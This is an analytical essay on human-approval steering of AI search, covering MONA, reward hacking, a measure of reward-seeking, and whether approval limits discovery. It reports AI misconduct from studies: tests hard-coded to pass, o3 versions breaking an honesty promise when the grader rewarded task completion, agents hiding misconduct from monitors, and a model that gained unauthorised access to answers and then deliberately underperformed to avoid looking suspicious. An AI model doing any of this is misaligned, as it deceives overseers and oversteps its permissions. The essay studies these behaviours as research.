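
MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as flattering the user in a single answer. In the test-writing task, the model could have written careful tests and then a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists this trick among the things current AI systems routinely do to score well, along with training on test data and playing down problems. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four tasks with built-in loopholes, including a flawed measure of success and an opportunity for the model to evaluate itself. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

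Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, and that designers can choose the size of a step. A step should be small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent cannot do unacceptable damage within it. This is practical for an agent that takes one short action at a time. But a very capable agent might do serious harm in a step so short that approving each one separately would make the agent nearly useless. Farquhar and colleagues concede that nobody knows how severe this constraint would be.

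An overseer can also predict an outcome without being able to judge it. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market, where traders bet on how much reward the agent will earn. In the loan task, some traders might notice the disguised nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would see only the high price and approve the summary, so an accurate prediction would lead the overseer to reward the hack.

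The number of artifacts to check is a more ordinary obstacle. FunSearch, a system in which a language model proposes and improves programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins, according to Sheth and colleagues. Checking each iteration for one minute would take a person more than eight years of full-time work. Sheth and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which cheap automated monitors check everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable or expensive ones, though how well this works depends on what the cheap monitors miss.

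Training against those monitors can make matters worse. Farquhar and colleagues compare it to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. An agent whose reward falls whenever a monitor detects misconduct may learn to hide misconduct rather than avoid it. MONA helps if the evasion takes several steps, because disguising an action doesn't make it look more useful to the overseer. For 2025 systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommended trying better monitoring before resorting to MONA, except where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable.

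Critics have also asked whether short-sighted training reliably produces short-sighted agents. In a discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, one participant worried that a method designed to give an AI only short-term desires might accidentally also give it long-term ones. A participant who favours MONA agreed that this could happen, but objected to treating it as inevitable. The theorem can't settle the question, because it describes what the training rewards, and an agent may acquire other motives. Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that giving a model a "character" might lead it to pursue hacks that the training never encouraged.

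### Reward-seeking

If an agent behaves well because it is supervised, its good behaviour is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility in language models. It calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its output. A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so distinguishing them requires making the grader's rewards conflict with those intentions.

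The researchers changed what the models believed by training them on thousands of artificial documents they had generated, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. They trained one copy of a model on documents describing a world in which the grader rewarded one behaviour and the developers or users preferred the opposite, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Putting the same information in the instructions would have been easier, but the model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested.

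Let *f* be some behaviour, such as using double quotation marks in code. *G* stands for the grader, *D* for the developers, and ¬*f* for the opposite behaviour. If *R* is how often a copy shows behaviour *f*, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A large positive gap means the model's behaviour favours what the grader prefers. The researchers first tested the method on three models they had trained to satisfy the grader, the users or the developers, and it identified the right target each time in a set of short programming tasks. For most comparisons they used a log-odds version of the gap, which still registers a difference when a behaviour is already very rare or very common.

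They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

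A second experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. On average, the original model shifted 33 points towards the grader's preference, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted 86 points.

The o3 versions were not the model that OpenAI released, and the result applies to the coding tasks in the study. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that something in the documents other than the preferences they described favoured one side. But it is hard to explain the difference between the early and late versions this way, because both went through the same procedure.

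The finding partly supports the predictability argument and partly undermines it. The late version was highly responsive to steering, and was nearly always honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An overseer whose signal was accurate and always present could rely on that. But the overseer learns nothing from this good behaviour about what the model will do when the signal is wrong or absent. Safety tests lose much of their value for the same reason. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that an overseer would have missed by looking only at the score. In Anthropic's account, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

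Training may make models more reward-seeking because finding out what the grader rewards is useful in every training task, whereas most other habits help in only a few. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training consists of 1,000 episodes. The general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards has 1,000 chances of reinforcement, whichever tasks the episodes come from. A habit specific to one task has as many chances if every episode comes from that task, but only ten if the episodes are split evenly among 100 tasks.

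*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a simplified mathematical model. In this model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over, but enough variety always makes up for a low starting rate within the range the model covers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

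If that is right, training an agent on an endless supply of new tasks could be particularly effective at producing reward-seeking, which supports the case for limiting variety. It also suggests that steering carries a risk, because the overseer who scores those tasks is the grader whose preferences the agent learns to follow. A search like Picbreeder, where users select pictures and no agent learns from a reward, doesn't raise the same problem.

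Steering can also spread traits that the overseer never considered. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adapts the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's frequency to how strongly the trait correlates with reproductive success. For language models, it replaces reproductive success with reward. The researchers simulated a trait that was correlated with the quality of an action but had no effect on the reward, and the equation tracked the trait's level closely. A trait can thus become more common because it accompanies what the overseer approves, if the model displays it at least sometimes. An overseer would have to know about these correlations as well as the approved behaviour to predict what a steered search will produce.

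Højmark and colleagues studied ordinary reinforcement learning, so their results don't show that approval rewards have the same effect. MONA removes the incentive to manipulate later rewards, but the model still has an incentive to look good to the overseer now, and it could learn to do that in a general way too.

### Drifting standards and predictable harm

What overseers approve of may change over time, even if nobody deceives them. Sheth and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which people spend so long with a system's artifacts that their preferences adapt to the system rather than the reverse. Inaccurate scientific claims or deceptive practices could gradually come to seem normal. The search would look increasingly safe because the overseers would predict its artifacts well and approve of nearly all of them. Sheth and colleagues describe this as a risk but do not measure it. Overseers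 could test for it by comparing their judgments of a sample with those of people who had never seen the system's work.

Recognising a harm doesn't ensure that anyone stops it, either. According to Farquhar and colleagues, developers can repair a misbehaving agent only if they notice the problem, find a remedy that leaves the agent working, are able to switch the agent off and replace it, and do all this before serious damage occurs. The researchers considered the last two conditions safe to assume for the systems of the time, but not for future agents that run critical processes or resist being switched off. The owner of the email inbox noticed the problem but couldn't halt the agent remotely. Overseers may also decide to tolerate a harm, particularly if it falls on other people.

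Finally, a system can be predictable and harmful. Ecoffet and colleagues recall a standard thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the planet's resources to make more of them. Nobody could foresee each of its moves, but the outcome would be easy to predict. The o3 experiment offers a real, much milder case. When the documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task, the late version broke its promise so reliably that it was easier to predict than the early version. Someone who knew about this grader and always guessed the more common outcome would have been wrong about the early version 40% of the time and about the late version only 13% of the time.

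## The argument that human approval puts a ceiling on discovery

Steering may make a search miss discoveries even when the overseers are honest, careful and expert. Overseers reward what looks good beforehand, but the best discoveries often look bad or pointless then, so a steered search will miss many of them. The argument requires only that nobody can recognise certain valuable artifacts, or the steps that lead to them, until later.

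Small errors of judgement can add up over a long route to a discovery. Suppose a discovery depends on ten intermediate artifacts, and an overseer has an 80% chance of approving each one. If there is no other route, the chance that the discovery remains possible is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With five independent routes of the same length, the chance that at least one is fully approved is about 43%. The loss therefore depends on both the number of routes to a discovery and how good the overseer is.

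### Human judgement as the ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025) apply the argument to AI agents in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores an agent's action, such as a proposed experiment, without seeing what follows. An agent trained on those scores can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues, so they expect it to run into "an impenetrable ceiling". They want agents to learn instead from grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment. For example, a language tutor could learn from its students' exam results, and an agent looking for new materials could learn from measurements of their strength.

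Silver and Sutton support this argument with a thought experiment. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by running experiments. Silver and Sutton expect an agent that never tests its inherited assumptions to keep repeating existing knowledge.

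People can still supply grounded rewards. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which measures a consequence, while an expert who scores the recipe only predicts one. Silver and Sutton therefore object to people judging an action before its consequences are known. MONA's approval rewards are a clear example of what they oppose, because the overseer must not use the outcome.

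"Impenetrable" is too strong if overseers have some foresight, as a simple model shows. Suppose that the candidates' real values and the overseer's predictions both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. If the overseer picks the most promising of *N* candidates, the expected value of that pick is

$$\rho \cdot m(N)$$

where *m*(*N*) is the expected value of the candidate that is really the best, and both are measured in standard deviations above the average. For 1,000 candidates, *m*(*N*) is about 3.24. With a correlation of 0.5, the overseer's pick is then about 1.62 standard deviations above the average. Testing 12 candidates at random and keeping the best would do as well. With a million candidates the figure rises to 2.43, which is worth about 80 random tests. The overseer's picks keep improving as the search grows, but slowly, and a cheap and reliable test of the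 results easily beats them.

The model assumes that the overseer can foresee the value of the best candidates as well as that of the others. If the very best candidates look worse than average, the overseer will keep passing them over however large the search becomes, and human approval will put a ceiling on discovery.

### Stepping stones

Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), make a similar argument against ambitious goals. People who pursue such a goal favour whatever resembles it, but the stepping stones that lead there often don't. An online review, *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, gives the computer as an example. Someone trying to build one a thousand years ago would probably not have started by researching vacuum tubes, though these were an important step towards the first computer.

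Stanley got the idea from Picbreeder. In one lineage that Earle and colleagues reproduce, the published images go from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. Stanley bred what he describes as the site's first car while trying to get more alien faces from one that another user had bred, according to *Dr. Ken Stanley and the Myth of the Objective (Part II)* (2015), an article from his university, UCF. He says that none of the theory would exist without that car.

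Woolley and Stanley's experiment, which used published images as targets, shows how large the effect can be. The algorithm had 20 attempts at each image, each running for up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures, compared with 15 pictures per generation in Picbreeder. Eleven attempts reached the crescent, one reached an eye and none reached the skull. The successful attempt at the eye took 4,840 generations, whereas a Picbreeder user had needed 12. The algorithm scored pictures by their similarity to the target. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of similarity would have done worse, because the eye's early ancestors look nothing like an eye and would have scored even lower.

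Later work shows that the failure was partly due to the search method. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reproduced the skull exactly with gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which adjusts all the connections little by little to reduce the error. They had to start from the structure of the network that Picbreeder's users had evolved, rearranged into regular layers. The copy was much more tangled inside. Changing a single connection in the original could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the copy it produced meaningless distortions. Pursuing a goal can therefore reproduce an image that somebody has already found, but the resulting version may be harder to build on.

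Picbreeder also counts against the broadest form of the ceiling argument, because people approved every ancestor of the skull and the car, choosing each picture for its own appeal. Stanley and Lehman object to judging by distance from a goal, and they recommend that people follow what they find interesting.

Silver and Sutton want to replace human taste with measured results such as exam scores, whereas Stanley and Lehman argue that mechanical metrics can't capture great achievement. Picbreeder, which had no overall goal, is a good example for Stanley and Lehman, and AlphaGo, which had a single, exact goal, is a good one for Silver and Sutton. The two cases may differ in what a score would reward along the way. AlphaGo could play a game to the end and learn which moves had helped it win, even if they had looked strange. But in Picbreeder, a picture's resemblance to a skull is a poor guide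 to whether pictures bred from it will become one.

### A free and a directed society

Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In the free one, scientists study whatever interests them and share all their findings. In the directed one, a central agency tightly controls what scientists work on and restricts what they may tell each other. Ecoffet and colleagues think the directed society would probably make much less progress, while the free one might publish discoveries that should have stayed secret. They conclude that nobody knows how to design a system of innovation that brings the most benefit with the least risk.

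The comparison appeals to intuition, and it combines restrictions on topics and on communication, which a steered AI search could separate. Its designer could let the search try anything inside a closed simulation and control only what leaves it. The directed society restricts both, so its slow progress wouldn't show how much harm comes from restricting topics alone.

A free society can also narrow its search if everyone in it makes the same judgement. Mathematicians did this for decades with the unit distance problem, described below, although no agency told them to.

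### Move 37 and AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game baffled top players, who understood only after the game how good it was. DeepMind said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. An overseer who scored moves by how sensible they looked would have had little reason to reward the move.

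Farquhar and colleagues concede that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. They still expect MONA to be capable of superhuman performance and to surpass an agent that only imitates people. Evaluating a plan is usually easier than devising one, so an overseer may recognise a good plan that no human would have thought of. This wouldn't have worked for Move 37, because experts couldn't tell it was a good move even when they saw it.

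AlphaGo first learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and knew only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days, a larger AlphaGo Zero won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger program that had started from human games. The researchers also trained a network only to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

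These results are weaker evidence against steering than they seem, because they concern human examples at the start of training, while the ceiling argument concerns human approval as the reward. AlphaGo, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were all rewarded for winning, and AlphaGo found Move 37 even though it started from human examples. AlphaGo Zero also had a better design than the program it beat 100–0. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same kind of network and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, although it also relied on features of the game that people had selected. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, so starting from human games did not limit it to a human level. The network trained to imitate human moves is the best evidence of a ceiling, since matching human choices more closely did not make it a stronger player.

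An overseer's taste can also change. Silver and Sutton note that AlphaZero, a later program that learned both chess and Go without human games, changed how people play them. A player who had studied its games might approve moves that would once have looked like blunders, but someone had to let a program play those moves before players could study them.

### The unit distance conjecture

Mathematics offers newer examples, and in these people had overlooked the discovery for much longer. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives at least

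$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some positive constant *c*. The exponent is slightly above 1, but the excess shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing ever larger sets of points with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. In the simplified proof that Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, published with their verification, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. That is tiny, but any fixed positive number refutes the conjecture.

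People had missed this route because one of its steps seems to achieve nothing. One can treat the points of Erdős's grid as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. A natural next step is to replace these with a richer number system, called a number field, whose degree is a measure of its complexity. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who checked the proof, explains that fixing any one number field and using more and more of its points gives Erdős's bound again. Nothing suggests that the choice of field matters, so there is no apparent reason to try a series of them. The model instead kept the limit on the size of the numbers fixed and let the degree of the field grow. An overseer who rewarded each step for improving the bound would have seen no improvement at the intermediate step of switching to a number field.

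Most experts also believed the conjecture was true. Timothy Gowers, who had given the problem a little thought, writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He considered letting the degree increase but found this daunting, because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. By contrast, the model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to build a counterexample. Thomas Bloom sees this as typical of AI's most surprising results, which often come from persevering with approaches that a person might dismiss as a waste of time.

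Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. The hint "look for a counterexample" gives one bit of information to someone who thinks the conjecture is equally likely to be true or false, but more to someone who expects it to be true. An expert who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false would gain log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, from learning that it was false. Gowers guesses that the full set of hints would be fairly short. If so, the discovery was well within human understanding, and a shared expectation that the conjecture was true had kept people away from it.

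Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the mathematicians who checked the proof could have found a counterexample if somebody had brought them together to look for one. But without the model's proof, they had no particular reason to look. She also warns that a celebrated success hides all the times AI systems have produced false proofs. Pursuing unlikely ideas takes effort, and a single success doesn't show how often that effort succeeds.

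A second system has since found much the same route. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that its developers gave it the problem without internet access, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model. Over 15 rounds of exploration, the system carried partial results, objections and failed attempts into the next round, and it ended with a 22-page draft built on the same central idea. This makes it less likely that the original discovery was a fluke, although the developers chose the problem after OpenAI's success and so already knew that AI could make progress on it.

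### The Jacobian conjecture

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, announced in July 2026, is even easier to check. The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map never flattens a small region, so it can be reversed near each point. The conjecture was that any such map can also be reversed as a whole.

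The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the following map, here with the variables renamed:

$$\begin{aligned} F(x,y,z) = \big(&(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\ &y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\ &2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\big) \end{aligned}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the input can't be determined from that output. A reader can confirm this by hand in a few minutes.

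Finding the map was much harder. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to vanish. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so the three that make up the map have 360. Tao therefore thinks it very unlikely that brute force would have found it. A geometric explanation came afterwards. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. If the cubic has three different linear factors, any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three inputs share an output.

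Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the map with the company's Fable 5 model and announced it in a casual social media post. In the post, he credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, and Tao noted in July that it remained open in two.

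In both cases, people gave an AI model a definite problem rather than an open-ended search. The model took a route they had not expected, and they could check the result. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes OpenAI's model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one specialised for mathematics.

These discoveries support the premise that valuable results can look unpromising beforehand. Their implications for steering depend on what the overseer approves. An overseer who scored each approach by its prospects might well have discouraged the attempt to disprove Erdős's conjecture. Scoring only the finished proof would have lost nothing, because experts could recognise a correct disproof even if they had expected a proof.

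### When the result is hard to check

Success can be checked exactly in Go, which has a rule for who has won, and in mathematics, which has proofs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that Move 37 was a triumph only because winning was exactly what AlphaGo's designers wanted. When the reward is flawed, a high-scoring strategy that people can't understand might be brilliant, or it might be a reward hack in a situation the designers never considered. Farquhar and colleagues don't think people can always tell which it is, or even notice that they need to ask.

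In the MONA test-writing experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write trivial tests, which led to worse programs. MONA did not teach this surprising strategy, but counting it as a discovery that MONA missed would treat a benefit of MONA as a cost.

An agent can raise some of the grounded signals that Silver and Sutton list, such as profit, exam results and "likes", without doing anyone any good. To address this, they propose letting users guide the reward. If someone asks to become fitter, a neural network combines signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a score, and the user's later satisfaction adjusts how it combines them. If an agent started to make too many paperclips, people would become concerned, and the reward could change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton admit that this doesn't guarantee alignment. They also expect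 people to have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and to find agents harder to interpret when they move away from human ways of thinking.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied to them in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025). He agrees that future AI may well learn mainly from experience but thinks their plan for controlling it would fail. He argues that agents trained this way would by default be indifferent to people and willing to deceive them whenever that raised the reward. Correcting the reward by trial and error works only while people can see what went wrong and can still change the reward, and a sufficiently capable agent could prevent both.

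Byrnes's objection is strongest for agents that understand how their own reward works and can influence the people who set it. It is much weaker for a program that plays Go or searches for proofs in a closed system, where there is no user to deceive and an exact rule decides success. Silver and Sutton's remedy also brings back some of the human judgement they wanted to remove. An agent could find a way to improve fitness that no doctor would have approved in advance, but the user's satisfaction might not reflect a valuable discovery that the user had never thought of wanting.

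Waiting for results has another drawback when a trial is slow or dangerous. Checking the three points of the Jacobian counterexample takes minutes and can't hurt anyone. A new drug still needs trials in the real world, and Silver and Sutton welcome this as a natural limit on the speed of AI progress. But nobody can run a trial of every compound an AI system might propose. People have to choose a few in advance, and they will probably leave out the ones that look pointless.

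## Measurements of what steering removes and adds

To measure how much steering limits discovery, researchers would have to run the same search with different amounts of steering and compare the results. Nobody appears to have done this on a large scale with people steering an open-ended search. The closest experiments use AI models as overseers, because researchers can loosen, repeat or replace a model's choices.

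### Picbreeder without people

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and had vision-language models, mostly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, make the choices. In each session, the model saw up to 100 images from the archive, branched from one of them or started from scratch, and had to publish an image after 20 generations. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated each setting six times.

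They measured quality by semantic recall. For each of 1,824 names of everyday things, they used a network that can compare words with pictures to find the closest match in the archive. The score is higher when the archive contains good likenesses of more things. To measure variety, they represented the images in a space where similar ones lie close together, picked 100 images as different from each other as possible, and drew a sphere of the same size around each. Visual coverage is the radius at which the spheres enclose the whole archive. Semantic coverage is the same measure applied to one-sentence captions that a model wrote for the images.

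The researchers then replaced some of the model's selections with random ones. They also ran a baseline in which every choice was random, including which images to branch from and which to publish.

| Who chose | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (every choice random) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, no random selections | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
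| Model, a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model, half of selections random | 0.085 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Model, all selections random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People (original Picbreeder) | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

With no random selections, the archives filled with dozens of near-copies of the same few forms, such as foxes and fishbones. Making a quarter of the selections random increased both kinds of coverage. When all selections were random, the extra visual coverage disappeared and recall fell. Recall still stayed slightly above the fully random baseline, possibly because the model continued to choose which images to branch from.

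In Earle and colleagues' table, recall fell only when at least half of selections were random. It was 0.088 with a quarter random and 0.087 with none, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers conclude that small amounts of randomness increase variety but reduce image quality. Their evidence for the loss of quality is their impression that the images looked less sharp and refined. They may be right, because recall depends only on the best match for each name, and the rest of the archive could get worse without affecting it.

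Compared with the fully random baseline, the model's steering made the images more recognisable but hardly changed either measure of variety. Random pictures probably differ in their details but mostly look like similar noise, so removing the overseer altogether adds little variety that a viewer would notice.

More varied overseers helped more than randomness did. The researchers gave the model different personalities, such as a bored teenager or someone looking for the yellow of a lemon rind. Ten personalities slightly reduced visual coverage. One that sought the dry red of terracotta filled part of the archive with nearly identical red swatches. With 1,000 personalities, coverage approached or exceeded that of the human archive. However, 10–20% of these archives consisted of noisy patterns that were rare in the other settings. The captioning model described these patterns in many different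 ways, which inflated semantic coverage, so the semantic score of 0.734 doesn't mean the models were more inventive than people.

The experiment used models in place of people throughout, so it can't establish how much variety human steering removes. The human archive came from many people with different tastes, while the default setting used one model that kept branching from the same images. The researchers also told the model to evolve images resembling familiar objects, so recall partly measures how well it followed that instruction. Results also varied by model. Gemini 3 Pro, though newer, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms.

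### How predictable human taste is

How far these results apply to human steering depends on how closely a model's taste resembles people's. In Gangloff's study of computer-checked mathematics, a language model and a simple statistical model both predicted fairly well which theorems contributors listed as main results. Gangloff also tested two other signs of approval, which were having a name and appearing on one of four curated lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems. The statistical model ranked an approved theorem above an unapproved one in 83% of pairs for both signs. The language model, which read only the statements, did so in 81% of pairs for the lists and 77% for names. Data on how often later proofs had used a theorem didn't improve the predictions, so most of what could be predicted was predictable as soon as someone had proved the theorem.

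These percentages are less impressive when a search can keep only a few results. Contributors had listed about 1.4% of theorems as main results. If a typical main result outranks 78% of the other theorems, the 22% ranked above it are still about 16 times as numerous as all the main results. A search that kept only its top-ranked theorems would therefore lose many that mathematicians single out as main results.

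Most of the taste that the statistical model captured was shared. Gangloff fitted one set of weights to all three kinds of approval and compared it with weights fitted to each kind separately. If *A* is the proportion of pairs ranked correctly, the shared part is

$$\frac{A_{\text{shared}} - 0.5}{A_{\text{own}} - 0.5}$$

where 0.5 is the result of guessing. For main results this is 0.258/0.283, or 91%, and for lists and names it is 99% and 98%. The shared weights favoured theorems with a long proof relative to the statement, resting on a deep chain of earlier results from several subfields. Giving each subfield its own weights made the predictions no better. Individual authors did have stable tastes of their own, but these were small compared with the shared part.

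The language model's advantage was in recognizing the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks. When it was also given the proofs, it roughly matched the statistical model on main results and did better on the curated lists. Its lead was about the same for undergraduate material as for famous theorems, which counts against the explanation that it had simply memorized well-known statements.

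Past selections also helped to predict later ones. Gangloff trained the statistical model on the curated lists from four dates in 2024 and 2025, then had it rank the theorems not yet on them. The theorems that curators later added had a median rank at the 87th to 89th percentile, and the language model did even better. But most of the additions were classical results, such as Roth's theorem, so the models were mainly predicting what curators would eventually list. It was much harder to predict which of a paper's results later authors would cite. Together, the two models ranked a cited result above an uncited one in about 60% of pairs.

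Advance approval failed most clearly for definitions. The language model ranked a main definition above another definition in only 55% of pairs, and the statistical model did so in 61%. Ranking definitions by how often later work had used them did better, at 68%, but a definition's form didn't predict that use. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for the theorems it makes possible, so an overseer judging definitions in advance would probably discard useful ones along with the rest. Gangloff suggests keeping new definitions provisionally and judging them by their use.

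This study measures agreement with mathematicians, so it doesn't show what their judgment misses. A valuable theorem everyone has overlooked counts as uninteresting in the data, and a model that also overlooks it gets credit for a correct prediction. Gangloff acknowledges that the people who review files and compile lists may be more conservative than mathematicians in general. High predictability therefore shows that a machine can imitate the steering, but not that the discovery cost is low.

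A model can also match people's average taste without reproducing their disagreements. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate how interesting 18 maths problems were, from 0 to 100. Some models' average ratings agreed with the human averages about as well as two halves of the human group agreed with each other. But the spread of ratings was different. On a measure of the distance between two sets of ratings, the two human halves were 9.5 points apart, while individual models were 12.4 to 21.9 points from the people. A pool of several models came about as close to the people as the human halves were to each other. The study used few problems, but it suggests that a single model with average taste could discard images that survived on Picbreeder because one unusual person liked them.

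### When more variety doesn't help

Adding variety is not a reliable remedy, even where success is easy to measure. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) studied harnesses, which are programs that repeatedly prompt a language model to improve on earlier attempts. A harness automatically scores each attempt and selects which ones to show the model next. The researchers built 12 simple harnesses and ran them on five problems, including packing 26 circles into a square and finding a short route through 100 cities.

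As the searches went on, successive attempts became more alike. The researchers tried five ways to prevent this, such as rejecting any attempt too similar to one already kept, or rejecting only exact duplicates. On average, the attempts became more varied in four of the five problems, though only slightly in two of them.

The remedies did not improve the results. In 25 comparisons (five remedies on five problems), the average best score was higher with the remedy only once, and by far less than the margin of error. On the route problem, two of the remedies clearly did harm, lengthening the average best route from 1,719 to about 1,775. Most of the other differences were too small or uncertain to count as harm. Three harnesses from other teams, which were more elaborate and designed with variety in mind, did better than the simple ones on two problems and worse on three. *Automated Discovery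 Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) likewise reports that exploring more of a search's history helped in some cases and destabilised the search in others.

The quality of the first 15 attempts was a better predictor of success, so Sakarvadia and colleagues spent part of the budget on independent attempts, then refined the best ones. With the same total budget, this did better on average than refining from the start or making only independent attempts. A similar first stage improved the three elaborate harnesses by 2–21%. The independent attempts were more varied than the refined ones. Variety was therefore useful at the beginning, when there were several starting points to choose from, but narrowing could be an advantage after a good start.

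These experiments used an automatic score for steering, and each problem had a fixed goal. They are evidence against the claim that more variety always leads to better solutions, but they don't test whether people steering by taste discard artifacts whose value no score would measure.

Variety may be more useful while the system is still learning what people want. An agent trained on people's preferences tends to produce similar behaviours, so comparing them teaches the reward model little. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) trained three agents together. One pursued only the learned reward, while the other two earned a bonus for behaving distinctively as long as their expected reward was at least 90% of the first agent's. In a simple navigation task, where higher scores are better, the group scored −211 after four comparisons and a leading single-agent method scored −406. After ten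 comparisons, the single agent was slightly ahead. In a second task, the group started behind but led by 146 to 111 after 20 comparisons. A program supplied all the preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would respond.

### People and novelty search

An older experiment, Woolley and Stanley's *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration* (2014), did put people in charge of evolving controllers for simulated robots in two mazes with misleading dead ends. It also tested automatic methods, including novelty search, which rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new regardless of its distance from the goal. In the method that combined human and automatic search, a person selected promising robots from a screen of 12, then chose whether the program would breed one new generation, run a short novelty search from the selected robots, or optimise them for reaching the goal.

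Six people each solved both mazes five times with the combined method. The table gives the average number of robots that each method tested before finding a solution.

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Person with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Person without novelty search | 12,741 | 24,447 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
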